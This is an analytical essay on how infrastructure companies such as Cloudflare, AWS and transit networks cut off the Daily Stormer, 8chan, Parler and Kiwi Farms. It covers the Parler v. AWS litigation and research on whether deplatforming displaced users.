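The test also fits the Daily Stormer badly, although Prince described both sites as lawless platforms. The Daily Stormer was mainly an edited publication, with a 17-page style guide for its writers. Its content was the result of editorial choices, so moderation by its owners would not have helped. The man charged with a mass shooting in Buffalo in 2022 cited another site, the forum 4chan, as an inspiration. But 4chan has banned some topics, and reasonable executives could easily disagree about whether it moderates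 enough to escape the lawless label.

A workable version of the test would probably have to include a warning. After Christchurch, Cloudflare could have told 8chan which changes it expected and by when, and ended the service if 8chan refused. 8chan would then have known the rule before losing its protection, and the public could have compared how Cloudflare treated 8chan and the next forum. Prince mentions no such warning. He acknowledged that defining a policy Cloudflare could enforce consistently was harder than dropping 8chan. Cloudflare was still improvising when it dropped Kiwi Farms in 2022, days after defending its own neutrality.

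### What happened to 8chan

Prince had little doubt that 8chan would return. The Daily Stormer had come back quickly through a Cloudflare competitor that advertised its refusal to respond to legal process, and the site was boasting of more readers than ever. He wrote that removing 8chan would ease the pressure on Cloudflare without solving the internet's problem.

8chan did return, as he had predicted, but it took longer than he expected. It first moved to BitMitigate, by then part of Epik, a registrar popular with far-right sites. BitMitigate and Epik rented servers from Voxility, which cut them off, saying that serving 8chan broke its acceptable use policy. This took down 8chan, the Daily Stormer and some unrelated Epik customers. Epik's chief executive, Rob Monster, had just defended serving 8chan on free-speech grounds. He now declined to host its content, citing doubts about the site's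 ability to moderate, though Epik still provided it with domain name services.

Similar refusals by suppliers, and by those companies' own suppliers, continued for more than a year. VanwaTech, listed in the table below, was a company Lim founded after leaving Epik.

| Date | Supplier | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Cloudflare and Tucows | They end attack protection and domain registration |
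| August 2019 | Voxility | It cuts off BitMitigate, and 8chan goes down again |
| October 2019 | Zare, a British server company | It withdraws, and a relaunch under the name 8kun fails |
| November 2019 | Media Land, a Russian host known for serving cybercriminals | It briefly brings 8kun online |
| November 2019 | Tucows | It drops the new domain, which 8kun had registered without Tucows noticing, and 8kun moves to another |
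| October 2020 | CNServers, an indirect supplier of VanwaTech | It cuts ties, and 8kun goes down briefly |
| January 2021 | DDoS-Guard, a Russian-owned protection company | It drops VanwaTech after a newspaper's questions, and VanwaTech finds an American replacement |

8chan was therefore off the open web for about three months, though users could still reach it through Tor or by typing its IP address. Its owner, Jim Watkins, said in August that the site was voluntarily offline until he had spoken to a congressional committee. That may explain part of the gap, but not the failed relaunch in October. Voxility was more responsible than Cloudflare for the longer outage. Its refusal showed that a provider willing to serve 8chan could not keep the site online if it depended on another company that was unwilling.

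After the site returned as 8kun, rioters used it to plan the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021, and some users discussed which politicians they would kill. The site is still online. VanwaTech suspended all its services in about May 2023. Its notice reserved the right to terminate users at its sole discretion, in almost the same words Prince had used about the Daily Stormer.

### The end of the Daily Stormer

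The Daily Stormer found another supplier after Voxility's refusal, but in September 2019 it lost BitMitigate for good. Monster told SPLC that the site had never paid "a penny" and had ignored offers of a paid plan when BitMitigate ended its free ones. Anglin said that BitMitigate would no longer put up with so many attacks at a price he could afford, and asked readers for $11,000. In a 2021 interview, Monster gave a more principled reason, saying that Epik stopped serving the site once it discovered the connection. His statement from the time is more credible, particularly because Anglin also described a dispute over money.

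Lim's VanwaTech took on the Daily Stormer. Anglin announced in March 2026 that he was closing the site, and it was gone by mid-April. The pseudonymous blogger librarianofcelaeno, in *A Night's Dark Journey on the Road to Nowhere*, attributes the closure to Anglin's belief that the war in Iran would turn nuclear. The blog is a weak source, but Anglin's announcement also mentioned war. The closure came almost nine years after Cloudflare's decision, and there is no sign that a supplier forced it.

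It is harder to establish whether the removals reduced the site's readership. The site's own claim that it gained readers is weak evidence. In 2019, SPLC still called it the most-read hate site in the world, but in a later profile of Anglin, SPLC wrote that the site "plummeted in popularity" after Charlottesville. Both could be true if the site lost many readers but stayed ahead of smaller rivals. The removals also coincided with lawsuits and a feud among white nationalists, so the decline can't be attributed to Cloudflare alone.

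### Too late, or wrong to act at all?

The SPLC thought Cloudflare had acted too late. It accused technology companies of indifference and noted that Cloudflare had resisted dropping both sites despite growing concern about harassment by their users. Fredrick Brennan, who created 8chan and cut ties with it in 2018, called for its closure after the El Paso shooting and thanked Cloudflare for acting.

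The complaint is stronger for 8chan, where people could see a pattern forming. If Cloudflare had dropped the site just after Christchurch and it had gone offline for three months, as it later did, it would have been down during the Poway attack in April but back before El Paso in August. That would at least have denied the Poway gunman 8chan's audience, but he might have posted his letter elsewhere and may already have been radicalised, so nobody can say that an earlier removal would have saved lives.

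EFF accepted that the companies had a legal right to drop the Daily Stormer but called the decisions a dangerous precedent for free speech (Morris, *Daily Stormer Takedown Is ‘Dangerous’ for Free Speech, Says Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2017). It warned that companies could use the same methods against other political views, including left-wing ones. The technology writer John Gruber (2017) disagreed, arguing that the Daily Stormer had a right to publish but no right to Cloudflare's services. He hoped the decision would remain a one-time exception, and acknowledged that only a handful of companies could stop large attacks and that the site was unreachable without one of them.

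Events over the next year gave EFF limited support. Five days after Cloudflare's decision, The Rebel Media, a right-wing outlet whose coverage had been sympathetic to the Charlottesville marchers, lost its domain registration on 24 hours' notice. But a year later, Fortune (2018) examined the suppliers of the conspiracy site InfoWars and found that back-end companies seemed willing to act only against "literal Nazis". Most could cancel service for any reason or none, and the transit provider Level 3 linked to terms that banned hateful and defamatory content. Since only reluctance held these companies back, they could change course quickly.

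Critics who would leave such sites to the courts can point to the judgments against Anglin. In 2019 federal judges ordered him to pay $4.1 million to a comedian he had falsely accused of terrorism, $14 million to Tanya Gersh, a Montana estate agent, and $725,000 to a Black student leader. He had directed harassment campaigns against Gersh and the student. The courts could focus on particular victims and posts, which Cloudflare's tools could not do. But Gersh sued in April 2017 and waited more than two years for a judgment, which she won because Anglin never appeared. SPLC, which represented her, thought he was unlikely to be able to pay in full.

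## Amazon Web Services removes Parler, and Parler sues

Parler was a social network that marketed itself to American conservatives as an alternative to Twitter. It said it had 15 million accounts, and it was a much more conventional business than the Daily Stormer or 8chan. AWS took it offline just after midnight on 11 January 2021, five days after supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Parler sued within hours, and the court filings show in unusual detail how a cloud company came to drop a large customer.

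### Seven weeks of complaints

Parler signed up with AWS in June 2018 by accepting the standard customer agreement. Parler reviewed posts only after someone reported them. Users it had trained as "jurors" then voted on whether a post broke the rules, and by January 2021 it had almost 600 of these jurors. In *Declaration of John Matze, Jr*, Parler's chief executive (Matze, 2021) swore that AWS had known about this system from the start and had never objected to it.

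AWS first complained to Parler on 17 November 2020. According to Amazon Web Services' *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021), AWS sent Parler two violent posts and asked whether they broke Parler's own policies. Parler replied two days later that it had referred one of them for investigation. Over the next seven weeks, AWS sent more than 100 further examples, including calls to assassinate liberal leaders, shoot police officers and kill Black and Jewish people. AWS said Parler removed such posts too slowly, sometimes only after several reminders.

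During the same months, AWS was trying to sell Parler more services. Matze described an offer of start-up financing in September, and meetings in November and December about moving Parler onto Amazon's own database software, which would have made it harder to leave. In December, an AWS account manager wrote that he understood Parler's concern about abuse reports and was "definitely in this journey with you." Parler (2021) said in its reply brief that AWS flagged no specific posts between 19 December and 8 January. The day after the riot, AWS told Parler to consider a general complaint about Parler's content "resolved".

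Both accounts can be true. AWS had repeatedly told Parler about particular posts, but it cited no warning from before 8 January that Parler might lose its service. Parler had good reason to know that AWS disliked the posts, but much less reason to expect a shutdown.

### The weekend of the shutdown

On Friday 8 January Twitter banned Trump, and many of his supporters expected him to move to Parler. Installations of Parler's app rose by 355%, and its software kept failing for about seven hours. By the end of that period Parler had a backlog of 26,000 unreviewed items that it said "potentially encouraged violence". Matze called them reports, not posts, so some may have been duplicates or complaints about harmless posts.

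Google removed Parler from its app store that evening. Apple gave Parler 24 hours to produce a plan for better moderation, then removed it on Saturday. People who already had the app could keep using it, because it still ran on AWS.

AWS's notice arrived at 5:19 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday and gave Parler until 11:59 p.m. on Sunday, a little under 31 hours. AWS wrote that it had reported 98 posts that clearly encouraged violence, that such posts were increasing, and that Parler's plan to rely on volunteers would not work. AWS promised to preserve Parler's data and help move it elsewhere. Parler said the site went offline at 12:10 a.m. on Monday.

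In a last call on Sunday night, Matze offered to screen posts automatically before publication and raised the possibility of buying Amazon's own software to do it. He said AWS told him its decision was final. Parler also claimed to have cut the backlog to about 1,000, but the claim is hard to rely on because its filings differ on when this happened. According to the reply brief, it was before the shutdown. Matze said in his declaration that Parler was still working through the 26,000 during the Sunday call and had got below 1,000 by 13 January, when the site had been offline for two days.

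Matze thought AWS wanted to deny Trump a platform and protect Twitter, a larger customer. His evidence was that an AWS representative kept asking whether Trump would join Parler, but a salesperson could equally have asked because the customer was about to grow. A group of Amazon employees had also publicly demanded that the company drop Parler. The riot on 6 January was probably the main reason AWS did so. Some of the posts AWS had flagged called for killings on 20 January, the day of Joe Biden's inauguration, and the riot made them much harder to dismiss as talk.

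AWS also told the court that people had used Parler to organise the attack on the Capitol. Parler denied it, and Matze said he knew of no arrested rioter with a Parler account. Parler's *Complaint* (2021), filed in a state court that March, cited a Forbes review of the charging documents for 223 people, in which 73 documents mentioned Facebook, 24 YouTube and 20 Instagram. Facebook had vastly more users than Parler, so these counts do not disprove AWS's claim. Parler later told Congress that it had referred violent posts to the FBI more than 50 times before the attack, so it did have a serious problem with such posts but was not ignoring all of them.

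### What Parler asked the court to do

Parler sued in federal court in Seattle on Monday morning and asked for an order restoring its service while the case went on. Judge Barbara Rothstein held a video hearing on 14 January and denied the request a week later in *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021).

A plaintiff seeking such an order normally has to show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of fairness favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Courts in the western United States also accept a weaker case on the merits if it raises serious questions and the plaintiff stands to lose far more than the defendant. Rothstein found that Parler met neither standard. Parler made no First Amendment claim, since AWS is a private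 company.

### Why the comparison with Twitter failed

Parler's first claim was under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Parler argued that AWS had shut it down to protect Twitter. It pointed out that "Hang Mike Pence" had trended on Twitter on 8 January and that AWS had done nothing about it.

The comparison failed because Twitter's feed did not run on AWS. The two companies had announced in December 2020 that AWS would start hosting the feed, but an AWS executive said under oath that this had not happened yet and that he knew of no timetable for it. AWS therefore could not have suspended tweets, and its acceptable use policy did not cover them.

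Rothstein's statement that AWS did not provide hosting to Twitter was a little too broad. The press release announcing their deal, which Parler quoted in its later complaint, said AWS already provided Twitter with storage and helped deliver its images, videos and advertisements. Parler could have asked whether any of that material broke AWS's rules.

Even a better comparison would not have saved the claim, because Section 1 requires an agreement between at least two parties, and a company that treats one customer more harshly than another may be acting alone. Parler had no evidence that AWS and Twitter had ever discussed it. The AWS executive swore that, to his knowledge, they had not, and that company policy forbade discussing one customer with another. Rothstein called Parler's evidence "dwindlingly slight". Parler had not yet been able to demand internal documents, where evidence of a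 secret agreement would normally appear, but she could judge only the evidence she had.

### Thirty days to fix a breach, or none

The contract claim looked stronger. Parler said the agreement gave it 30 days to cure a breach, and AWS had given it little more than one day. The dispute was over how four provisions of the agreement fit together.

| Provision | What it said |
|---|---|
| Section 4.2 | The customer must ensure that its users' content does not violate AWS's policies |
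| Section 6 | AWS may suspend service "immediately upon notice" for several reasons, including a breach by the customer |
| Section 7.2(b)(i) | Either party may terminate if the other commits a material breach and does not cure it within 30 days of notice |
| Section 7.2(b)(ii) | AWS may terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it has the right to suspend under section 6 |

Parler relied on section 7.2(b)(i), which contains a 30-day period, but AWS does not need that clause to terminate a customer. If a user posts a death threat, for example, the customer has breached section 4.2, because AWS's acceptable use policy bans harmful and "otherwise objectionable" content. That breach allows AWS to suspend the customer under section 6, and the right to suspend allows it to terminate immediately under section 7.2(b)(ii).

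Parler did not deny that users' posts had violated the policy, and it did not mention section 7.2(b)(ii) in its briefs, so Rothstein found that it would probably lose. The parties also disagreed about whether AWS had suspended the account, as AWS wrote in its email, or terminated it, as AWS's offer to help Parler move its data suggested. Rothstein thought this made no difference at that stage, because the contract allowed both on the same grounds.

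Parler answered the point about section 7.2(b)(ii) only in its later complaint. It argued that if AWS can terminate immediately for any breach, the 30-day clause is meaningless, and courts try not to read contracts that way. AWS's reading is very one-sided, but it would still leave the clause with some effect. The clause applies to either party, so a customer that wants to leave because AWS has broken the contract must first give AWS 30 days to fix the breach.

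Parler had a better argument about the word "ensure" in section 4.2. No social network can guarantee that no user will post a threat, so if "ensure" means "guarantee", every social network on these terms is always in breach. AWS had known for two and a half years that Parler moderated posts after they were published, and had kept serving it. Parler said the court should read the contract in light of that history and resolve any doubt against AWS, which had written it. A judge might well have accepted that an occasional bad post was no breach. The backlog would have been harder to defend, because it suggested that Parler's usual system could no longer keep up.

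*Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post by the law professor Eric Goldman and a co-author, gives two views on whether the result was fair. The co-author wrote that the resolution "felt unfair" because a notice period ought to bind both sides unless there are extenuating circumstances. Goldman was less sympathetic. He noted that every host reserves similar rights, that AWS's own network suppliers probably impose similar terms on it, and that Parler had chosen to rely on one company for a service it could not do without.

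Goldman is right about the law and industry practice, but his advice not to depend on one supplier would have helped only if a second supplier had been willing to keep Parler as a customer.

### Interference, irreparable harm and public safety

Parler's third claim alleged that AWS had unlawfully interfered with Parler's relationships with its users. Under Washington law, Parler had to show, among other things, that AWS acted for an improper purpose or by improper means. Exercising a contractual right in good faith does not meet that requirement. The claim therefore depended on Parler's other two claims, and Rothstein found only "the scantest speculation" that AWS had acted improperly.

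AWS had also argued that Section 230 protected it from the competition and interference claims. Rothstein did not mention this defence, presumably because she did not need it.

Irreparable harm means harm that money cannot repair later. The threat of going out of business can count, and Parler said it faced that threat. But Matze had told users on the night of the notice that Parler should be running again within 12 hours of losing AWS, because it had never relied on Amazon's proprietary technology. Parler's brief later conceded that damages could compensate for much of the harm. Rothstein did not decide whether Parler would probably go out of business, but thought the concession substantially weakened its case.

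Parler said it was already building a better moderation system, but Rothstein answered that restoring the service before that system was ready would bring back the same kind of posts. She was firmest in rejecting any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host them. She accepted that Parler might lose more money than AWS, but thought that forcing AWS to reinstate Parler would interfere with its efforts to stop people using its services to promote violence.

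### What the order left open

Rothstein decided only that AWS did not have to restore the service while the case continued. She did not dismiss any of the claims, and she ruled without seeing internal documents or hearing witnesses cross-examined. She did not decide whether AWS was right to call the shutdown a suspension, or whether a social network breaches the agreement each time a user posts a threat. She also did not ask whether AWS treated other customers with similar content the same way. Goldman's co-author doubted that it did, and thought the news and public relations had influenced AWS's decision to remove Parler.

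The order is also a weak precedent for cases where the customer has a different contract or a smaller moderation problem. Parler had admitted the violations and the backlog. A customer that disputed the facts, or had negotiated a real cure period, would have a much better chance. The shutdown prompted proposals to make companies such as AWS common carriers, but Rothstein was applying existing law.

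### The second lawsuit

Parler, which already had a new host, dropped the federal case on 2 March 2021 and sued Amazon in a Washington state court the same day. It now wanted money instead of reinstatement, according to MyNorthwest's *Parler drops Amazon lawsuit, then files new one in King County court* (2021).

The new complaint left out the federal competition claim. It repeated the contract claim in more detail and added claims that AWS had acted in bad faith, broken Washington's consumer protection law and defamed Parler by leaking the notice to BuzzFeed. AWS denied that the press had the notice before Parler did, and said Parler had misread the time zone on the email.

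Some of the new allegations were weak. Parler suggested that AWS had planted a violent post, because AWS had a screenshot of it taken nine seconds after it appeared. Someone watching new posts arrive could have taken the same screenshot. Parler also accused Amazon of secretly selling its users' data, but Parler's own poor security had made it easy for a researcher to copy nearly all of its public posts just before the shutdown.

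AWS moved the case to federal court on 3 March, and the two sides spent six months arguing over which court should hear it. Goldman (2021) explains the manoeuvre in *Catching Up on the Parler v. AWS Dispute*. A defendant sued in its home state usually can't move the case to federal court solely because the parties come from different states. But the rule refers to defendants who have been "served", so AWS acted before Parler had formally delivered the papers. Lawyers call this tactic "snap removal", and courts disagree about whether to allow it.

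A limited liability company such as Parler counts as a citizen of every state where its owners are citizens, so the federal court needed to know who owned it. Amazon accused Parler of hiding that information. On 17 September 2021, Rothstein sent the case back to the state court, as Parler had asked. The Chronicle, a Washington newspaper, reported that she sealed the order to protect information about Parler's ownership, but that badly redacted filings had already shown that the conservative donors Rebekah and Jennifer Mercer controlled the company.

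No later ruling, trial or settlement appears to have become public, so it is unclear how the case ended. Apparently, no court ever finally decided what the 30-day clause meant.

### Five weeks offline

Other suppliers soon left too. The messaging service Slack cancelled the account Parler used to coordinate its jurors, which made moderation harder when Parler was under pressure to do more of it. The payment company Stripe ended its contract, as did ScyllaDB, a supplier of specialised database software, which gave Parler the 30 days' notice that AWS had not. Matze said AWS's public accusations had scared off suppliers and possible new hosts. Parler argued in a filing, reported by Fortune (2021), that a shrinking number of large companies dominated cloud services.

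Parler moved its domain name to Epik, the registrar that had helped 8chan, but Epik would not host the site. Epik ran many of its own domain name servers on AWS, so Amazon was still indirectly serving Parler. On 17 January a single page appeared at Parler's old address, with a message from Matze promising to return. DDoS-Guard, the Russian-owned company that dropped 8kun's supplier the same month, was protecting the page from attack. The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler?*, an Associated Press report, described DDoS-Guard as Parler's host, which the company denied.

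Matze now said Parler would be hard to restore because it had depended so heavily on Amazon's engineering, contradicting what he had told users on 9 January. His later account is more believable. Parler's public confidence had also hurt its case in court, because AWS quoted it as proof that the harm would be brief.

Parler reopened to existing users on 15 February, without its old posts, hosted by SkySilk, a small cloud company in Los Angeles. SkySilk said that it did not endorse hate but refused to be "judge, jury, and executioner", and that Parler was taking the necessary steps to monitor its platform better. Parler had begun to use software as well as people to look for violent posts. It had also put a filter over attacks based on race, religion, sex or sexual orientation, though users could click through it.

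Apple rejected these changes in February and readmitted Parler in May, after Parler agreed to block hateful posts in the iPhone version of its app. Google readmitted it in September 2022. Apple's approach looks more effective than AWS's at changing a customer's behaviour, because Parler could return to the App Store by improving its moderation. AWS had flagged individual posts for weeks, but when it finally objected to the whole moderation system, it left Parler no time to fix it.

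### Parler's decline and the fight over its value

Parler never recovered its momentum. Sensor Tower, an app research firm, estimated that monthly downloads fell from 517,000 in December 2020 to 11,000 in June 2021. The shutdown and the app store bans surely both contributed, but downloads had already dropped sharply by early December, after the excitement of the November election had passed. Twitter's ban on Trump produced another surge in January, but AWS cut Parler off before it was clear whether the surge would last.

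Parler's board, led by Rebekah Mercer, dismissed Matze on 29 January 2021, while the site was still down. In 2022 its owners formed a new parent company and bought a cloud provider, planning to serve businesses that feared losing their hosts. Kanye West agreed to buy the social network that October, but the deal collapsed within weeks. The media company Starboard bought the parent company in April 2023 and closed the network the same day, saying that no reasonable person still believed in "a Twitter clone just for conservatives". New owners bought the network that December and relaunched it by invitation in 2024. The network seems to have survived in some form, although Salvatore (2026) called it defunct in *Parler Backers Hijacked Social Media Co. From CEO, Jury Told*.

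That article, in the legal news service Law360, covered the trial of a lawsuit Matze had brought in Nevada. He accused Mercer and others of scheming to strip him of his job and his 40% stake. The defendants relied on a valuation of $10.81 for the entire company, which Matze's lawyer called "bunk", Salvatore (2026) reported from the closing arguments. Matze said his stake had been worth up to $100 million. On 2 October 2026 the jury awarded him nearly $11.1 million, including $250,000 in punitive damages (Salvatore, 2026).

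The verdict did not concern Amazon, but it gives a rough idea of what Parler was worth after the shutdown. If the jury was simply pricing a 40% stake, it valued the whole company at about $27 million. Parler had told the state court that it was worth $1 billion just before the shutdown. Nobody can say how much of the difference AWS caused, because the $1 billion figure was Parler's own and came from a period when the company expected Trump to join.

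### Where Parler's users went

The shutdown gave researchers a chance to measure whether users moved to other platforms. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used data from Nielsen, which pays people to let it track their internet use. The data covered 76,677 Americans on desktop computers and 36,028 on phones. Earlier studies had mostly counted posts, but the Nielsen data also included people who read without posting and could be used to follow them across many sites.

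The researchers looked at Parler and ten other platforms with looser moderation than Facebook or YouTube, including Gab, Rumble, Telegram and 8kun. Total use of these platforms was higher while Parler was offline than before. The riot and Trump's ban from Twitter could have sent new people to all of them, so the increase alone does not show that the shutdown backfired.

To separate these effects, the researchers compared two groups. One had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 (135 people on desktop and 209 on phones). The other had spent more than three minutes on the other fringe platforms but less than that on Parler (265 and 387). The researchers matched the groups on demographics and earlier activity. They then measured how each group's chance of visiting a platform on a given day changed between December and the period from 11 January to 25 February, and subtracted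 one change from the other:

effect of the shutdown = change among Parler users − change in the comparison group

For example, if Parler users' chance of visiting another fringe platform had risen by 12 percentage points and the comparison group's by 1, the estimated effect would be 11 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if Parler had stayed online.

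| Chance of visiting on a given day | Desktop, percentage points (95% interval) | Phone, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 (−10.4 to −4.4) | −17.6 (−21.7 to −13.5) |
| Other fringe platforms | +10.9 (5.9 to 15.9) | +15.9 (10.2 to 21.7) |
| All fringe platforms, including Parler | Small, not statistically significant | Small, not statistically significant |

The shutdown kept people off Parler, but they offset this with more activity elsewhere. Their use of mainstream platforms such as YouTube and Twitter did not change significantly.

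The main assumption is plausible. The two groups followed similar trends in December, and the researchers found no false effects in placebo tests. However, the comparison group was already using the platforms that Parler's users moved to. If the newcomers made Gab livelier, the comparison group may have visited more often too, and the study would then understate the movement. The study also treats Parler as offline until 25 February, although existing users could return from the 15th, so it probably slightly understates the fall in Parler use. The two samples included only 344 Parler users, so the study could have missed a modest change in total activity.

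A bigger limitation is that the study counted visits, not what people saw or did. AWS said it was trying to prevent violence around the inauguration, and a network whose users scatter across ten platforms may be worse at organising an attack even if they spend as much time online as before. Visit counts cannot show whether that happened. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that suppliers might achieve more by acting earlier or against several fringe platforms at once. That would probably reduce displacement, but suppliers would also be cutting off platforms that had not had a crisis like Parler's.

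*Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) compared posts from before and after Parler adopted stricter rules, using Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity and similar qualities. Existing users' scores all fell, and they shared far fewer links to conspiracy and pseudoscience sites. But they shared more links to other questionable news sources, and they may have been posting harsher things on Gab or Telegram.

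## Kiwi Farms: a months-long attempt to remove a forum, measured

Kiwi Farms is a web forum whose users mock and often harass individuals, many of them transgender or autistic. Joshua Moon, a former 8chan administrator, launched it in 2013. Harassment by its users contributed to at least three suicides. In the autumn of 2022, one infrastructure provider after another tried to force the forum offline. The effort lasted longer than the removals of the Daily Stormer and 8chan and involved providers lower in the stack. It is also much better measured, because Cambridge researchers had been copying the forum's public posts for years.

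The forum had already lost suppliers, including Google's advertising service, Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and hundreds of small hosting companies (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023, *No Easy Way Out*). DreamHost stopped registering the forum's domain name in July 2021, after a software developer whom the forum's users had harassed died by suicide, but gave the forum 14 days to find another registrar. These refusals probably cost Moon money, but the forum kept growing.

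### Three days between the policy and the block

On 5 August 2022 a Kiwi Farms member sent police in London, Ontario, a false message that the trans activist Clara Sorrenti had committed murders and was planning more. This is called "swatting", and it is meant to send armed police to the victim's home. Police held Sorrenti for more than ten hours, and forum users then tracked her to a hotel. On 22 August she launched a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare, which protected the forum from DDoS attacks, drop it as a customer.

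Cloudflare answered on 31 August with a long statement of its abuse policy, which did not name the forum. Prince and Starzak divided the company's products into three groups. Where Cloudflare hosts content, it may remove anything that reveals sensitive personal information or incites violence, which describes much of Kiwi Farms. But another company hosted the forum, which used Cloudflare for security, and Cloudflare said it would keep providing security services to customers it found repugnant. The third group, core services such as domain name lookups, had even stronger protection from being cut off.

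They compared ending security services over content to a fire department ignoring fires in the homes of immoral people. They also said that after Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, a much larger number of authoritarian governments asked it to stop protecting human rights organisations, often quoting its own justifications for dropping the two sites. They gave no figures for the increase, which Prince had feared in 2017.

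Cloudflare had already applied the distinction between hosting and attack protection to Kiwi Farms. In late August, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said that someone claiming to be a forum moderator had swatted her. Cloudflare then stopped the forum from customising its error pages, which the policy counts as a hosting product, but left its attack protection in place.

Cloudflare passes most complaints on to the website's operator and host because it can't remove content it doesn't host. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and other online abuse, calls this troublesome. Cloudflare has more influence over such sites than its inability to remove content suggests, since attackers took the Daily Stormer offline as soon as Cloudflare withdrew its service.

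Three days after publishing the policy, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince wrote that threats against specific people had escalated over the previous 48 hours into "an unprecedented emergency and immediate threat to human life". For two weeks, Cloudflare had been reporting possible crimes to police in several countries. The police were investigating, but more slowly than the danger was growing.

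### Did the emergency fit the policy?

Prince said that the policy still stood and that nobody should treat the block as a precedent. But the policy allowed Cloudflare to end security services only for customers under sanctions, for content illegal in the United States or in response to legal orders. It had no exception for emergencies, so Cloudflare broke the policy as written.

The decision is easier to reconcile with the policy's reasoning. Prince and Starzak objected to dropping customers because their content is disgusting, and a threat to kill a particular person is more than that. A telephone company that serves racists might still cut off a caller to prevent an attack. But blocking the website didn't stop anyone who already had a victim's address, and Prince acknowledged that the forum's users might feel more isolated and lash out. At most, he could expect to temporarily disrupt the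 place where they encouraged one another.

Outsiders also can't check how much had changed in those 48 hours, because Prince quoted none of the threats. Vu and colleagues scored posts with Perspective, the same Google tool that researchers used on Parler. Among existing members, average toxicity rose by roughly 30–50% two days after Sorrenti's campaign began, then returned to normal within days, more than a week before the block. An average over thousands of posts could easily hide a few credible threats, so the scores neither support nor contradict Prince's account.

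He denied that Cloudflare had acted directly because of the campaign. But he said the campaign had made the forum's users more aggressive, and that their aggression had created the emergency. If other providers followed the same rule, campaigners could get a site removed by provoking its users into making threats, and the people they threatened would bear the risk.

Prince's complaint about the law is more persuasive. He wanted infrastructure providers to have a way to work quickly with legal authorities when someone's life is in danger, so that a company would not have to decide alone. Vu and colleagues agree that existing arrangements with police can be too slow. Prince did not specify who should decide or what evidence they would need. He said that waiting for legal process would have been appropriate with the Daily Stormer and 8chan, which amounts to withdrawing his earlier argument for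 dropping those sites.

### From attack protection to the Tier 1 networks

Kiwi Farms moved to a Russian domain name and to DDoS-Guard, the company that had protected Parler's holding page. DDoS-Guard dropped the forum two days later, saying that moderating content was not its job without a court order, but that it could restrict customers who broke its acceptable use policy. The forum then used DiamWall for attack protection and VanwaTech, 8kun's supplier, for hosting.

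DiamWall quit on 15 September, as did the provider of the forum's .top domain name. DiamWall said that giving in to public pressure was bad policy, but made an exception because the forum was "revolting". Prince had rejected that reason less than two weeks earlier, writing that revolting content alone did not create an emergency. DiamWall later deleted its statement.

In October, transit providers also began refusing to carry Kiwi Farms' traffic. Networks announce to their neighbours which internet addresses they can deliver traffic to, and the neighbours pass the announcements on. A transit provider can reject the announcement for a site's addresses, so that its customers have no route to the site through it. It can also accept traffic for the site and discard it, which engineers call blackholing. From 23 October, four of the world's roughly 15 Tier 1 networks (Lumen, Arelion, GTT and Zayo)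 intermittently rejected the site's announcements or discarded its traffic, citing their acceptable use policies. Voxility, which had cut off 8chan's supplier in 2019, did the same.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August | Large DDoS attack | Posts fall by about 35% and recover the next day |
| Late August | Access or transit networks blackhole the site | Two silent days |
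| 3 September | Cloudflare blocks it | Activity falls by about 20% |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard withdraws | The Russian address stops working |
| 15 September | DiamWall and the .top provider withdraw | All addresses, including the one on Tor, are down by the 18th; the forum returns on the 27th |
| 23 October | Zayo blocks it | Offline for a week |
| 22 December | Networks blackhole it again | Activity falls by about 70%, briefly |

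The suppliers' actions may not fully explain the long outage in September. Hackers broke into the forum at about the time it went offline, and Moon told users to assume that their email addresses, passwords and IP addresses had leaked. The operators then made everyone reset their passwords.

Civil-liberties groups such as the Protect the Stack coalition object to infrastructure providers policing content at all. The objection is strongest for transit providers, which have the least precise tools and usually no contract with the site. Prince and Starzak called it "deeply troubling" when access providers blackhole a site without explanation, even under a court order. Vu and colleagues add that once activists have shown that such companies will act as moderators, politicians will be tempted to pressure them too.

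Those who wanted Kiwi Farms gone could reply that they had no one left to ask but the transit providers, the nearest companies to the forum that Moon did not control. By the end of 2022 the forum's host was 1776 Solutions, a company Moon had founded. Cloudflare usually advises people to complain to a site's operator or its host, and here both complaints would have gone to Moon.

Liz Fong-Jones, a software engineer whom the forum had targeted, made a similar argument in court. In 2023 she sued Flow Chemical, a Brisbane company, for defamation, alleging that it was helping keep Kiwi Farms online. The court ordered the company and its director to pay her A$445,000 plus costs. But they did not defend the case, so the judgment does not settle whether a supplier is responsible for what such a forum publishes.

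The reply is convincing about Moon, but it would also justify cutting off many other people. A dissident who expects trouble would be wise to run her own host too, and she would then depend on the same few networks. If transit providers are to act at all, they would need a narrower reason than that the customer runs his own host, such as a court ruling that the site is breaking the law.

### What the researchers measured

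Vu and colleagues collected every public post on Kiwi Farms from January 2013 to the end of 2022, a total of 10.1 million posts by 59,160 people. They added 525,000 messages from the forum's two Telegram channels and 4.6 million posts from Lolcow Farm, its main rival, to see whether users moved there.

To measure visits by people who read without posting, the researchers used a free trial of Similarweb, which estimates web traffic. The data covered the forum's six main addresses from July to December 2022. They checked Similarweb's estimates against 19 million traffic records from their own systems, grouped into visits. Similarweb undercounted traffic but tracked its rises and falls fairly well, with a correlation of 0.83.

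They then compared daily activity before and after 3 September. Their measure of the size of the change, Cliff's delta, takes every possible pair of one earlier day and one later day:

delta = share of pairs in which the later day was busier − share in which it was quieter

A delta of 0 means that neither period tended to be busier, and −1 means that every later day was quieter than every earlier one. The delta for posts on Kiwi Farms was −0.89, so when each earlier day is paired with each later day, the later day was quieter in about 94% of pairs.

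| Daily measure | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|
| Posts on Kiwi Farms | −0.89 |
| Active users on Kiwi Farms | −0.90 |
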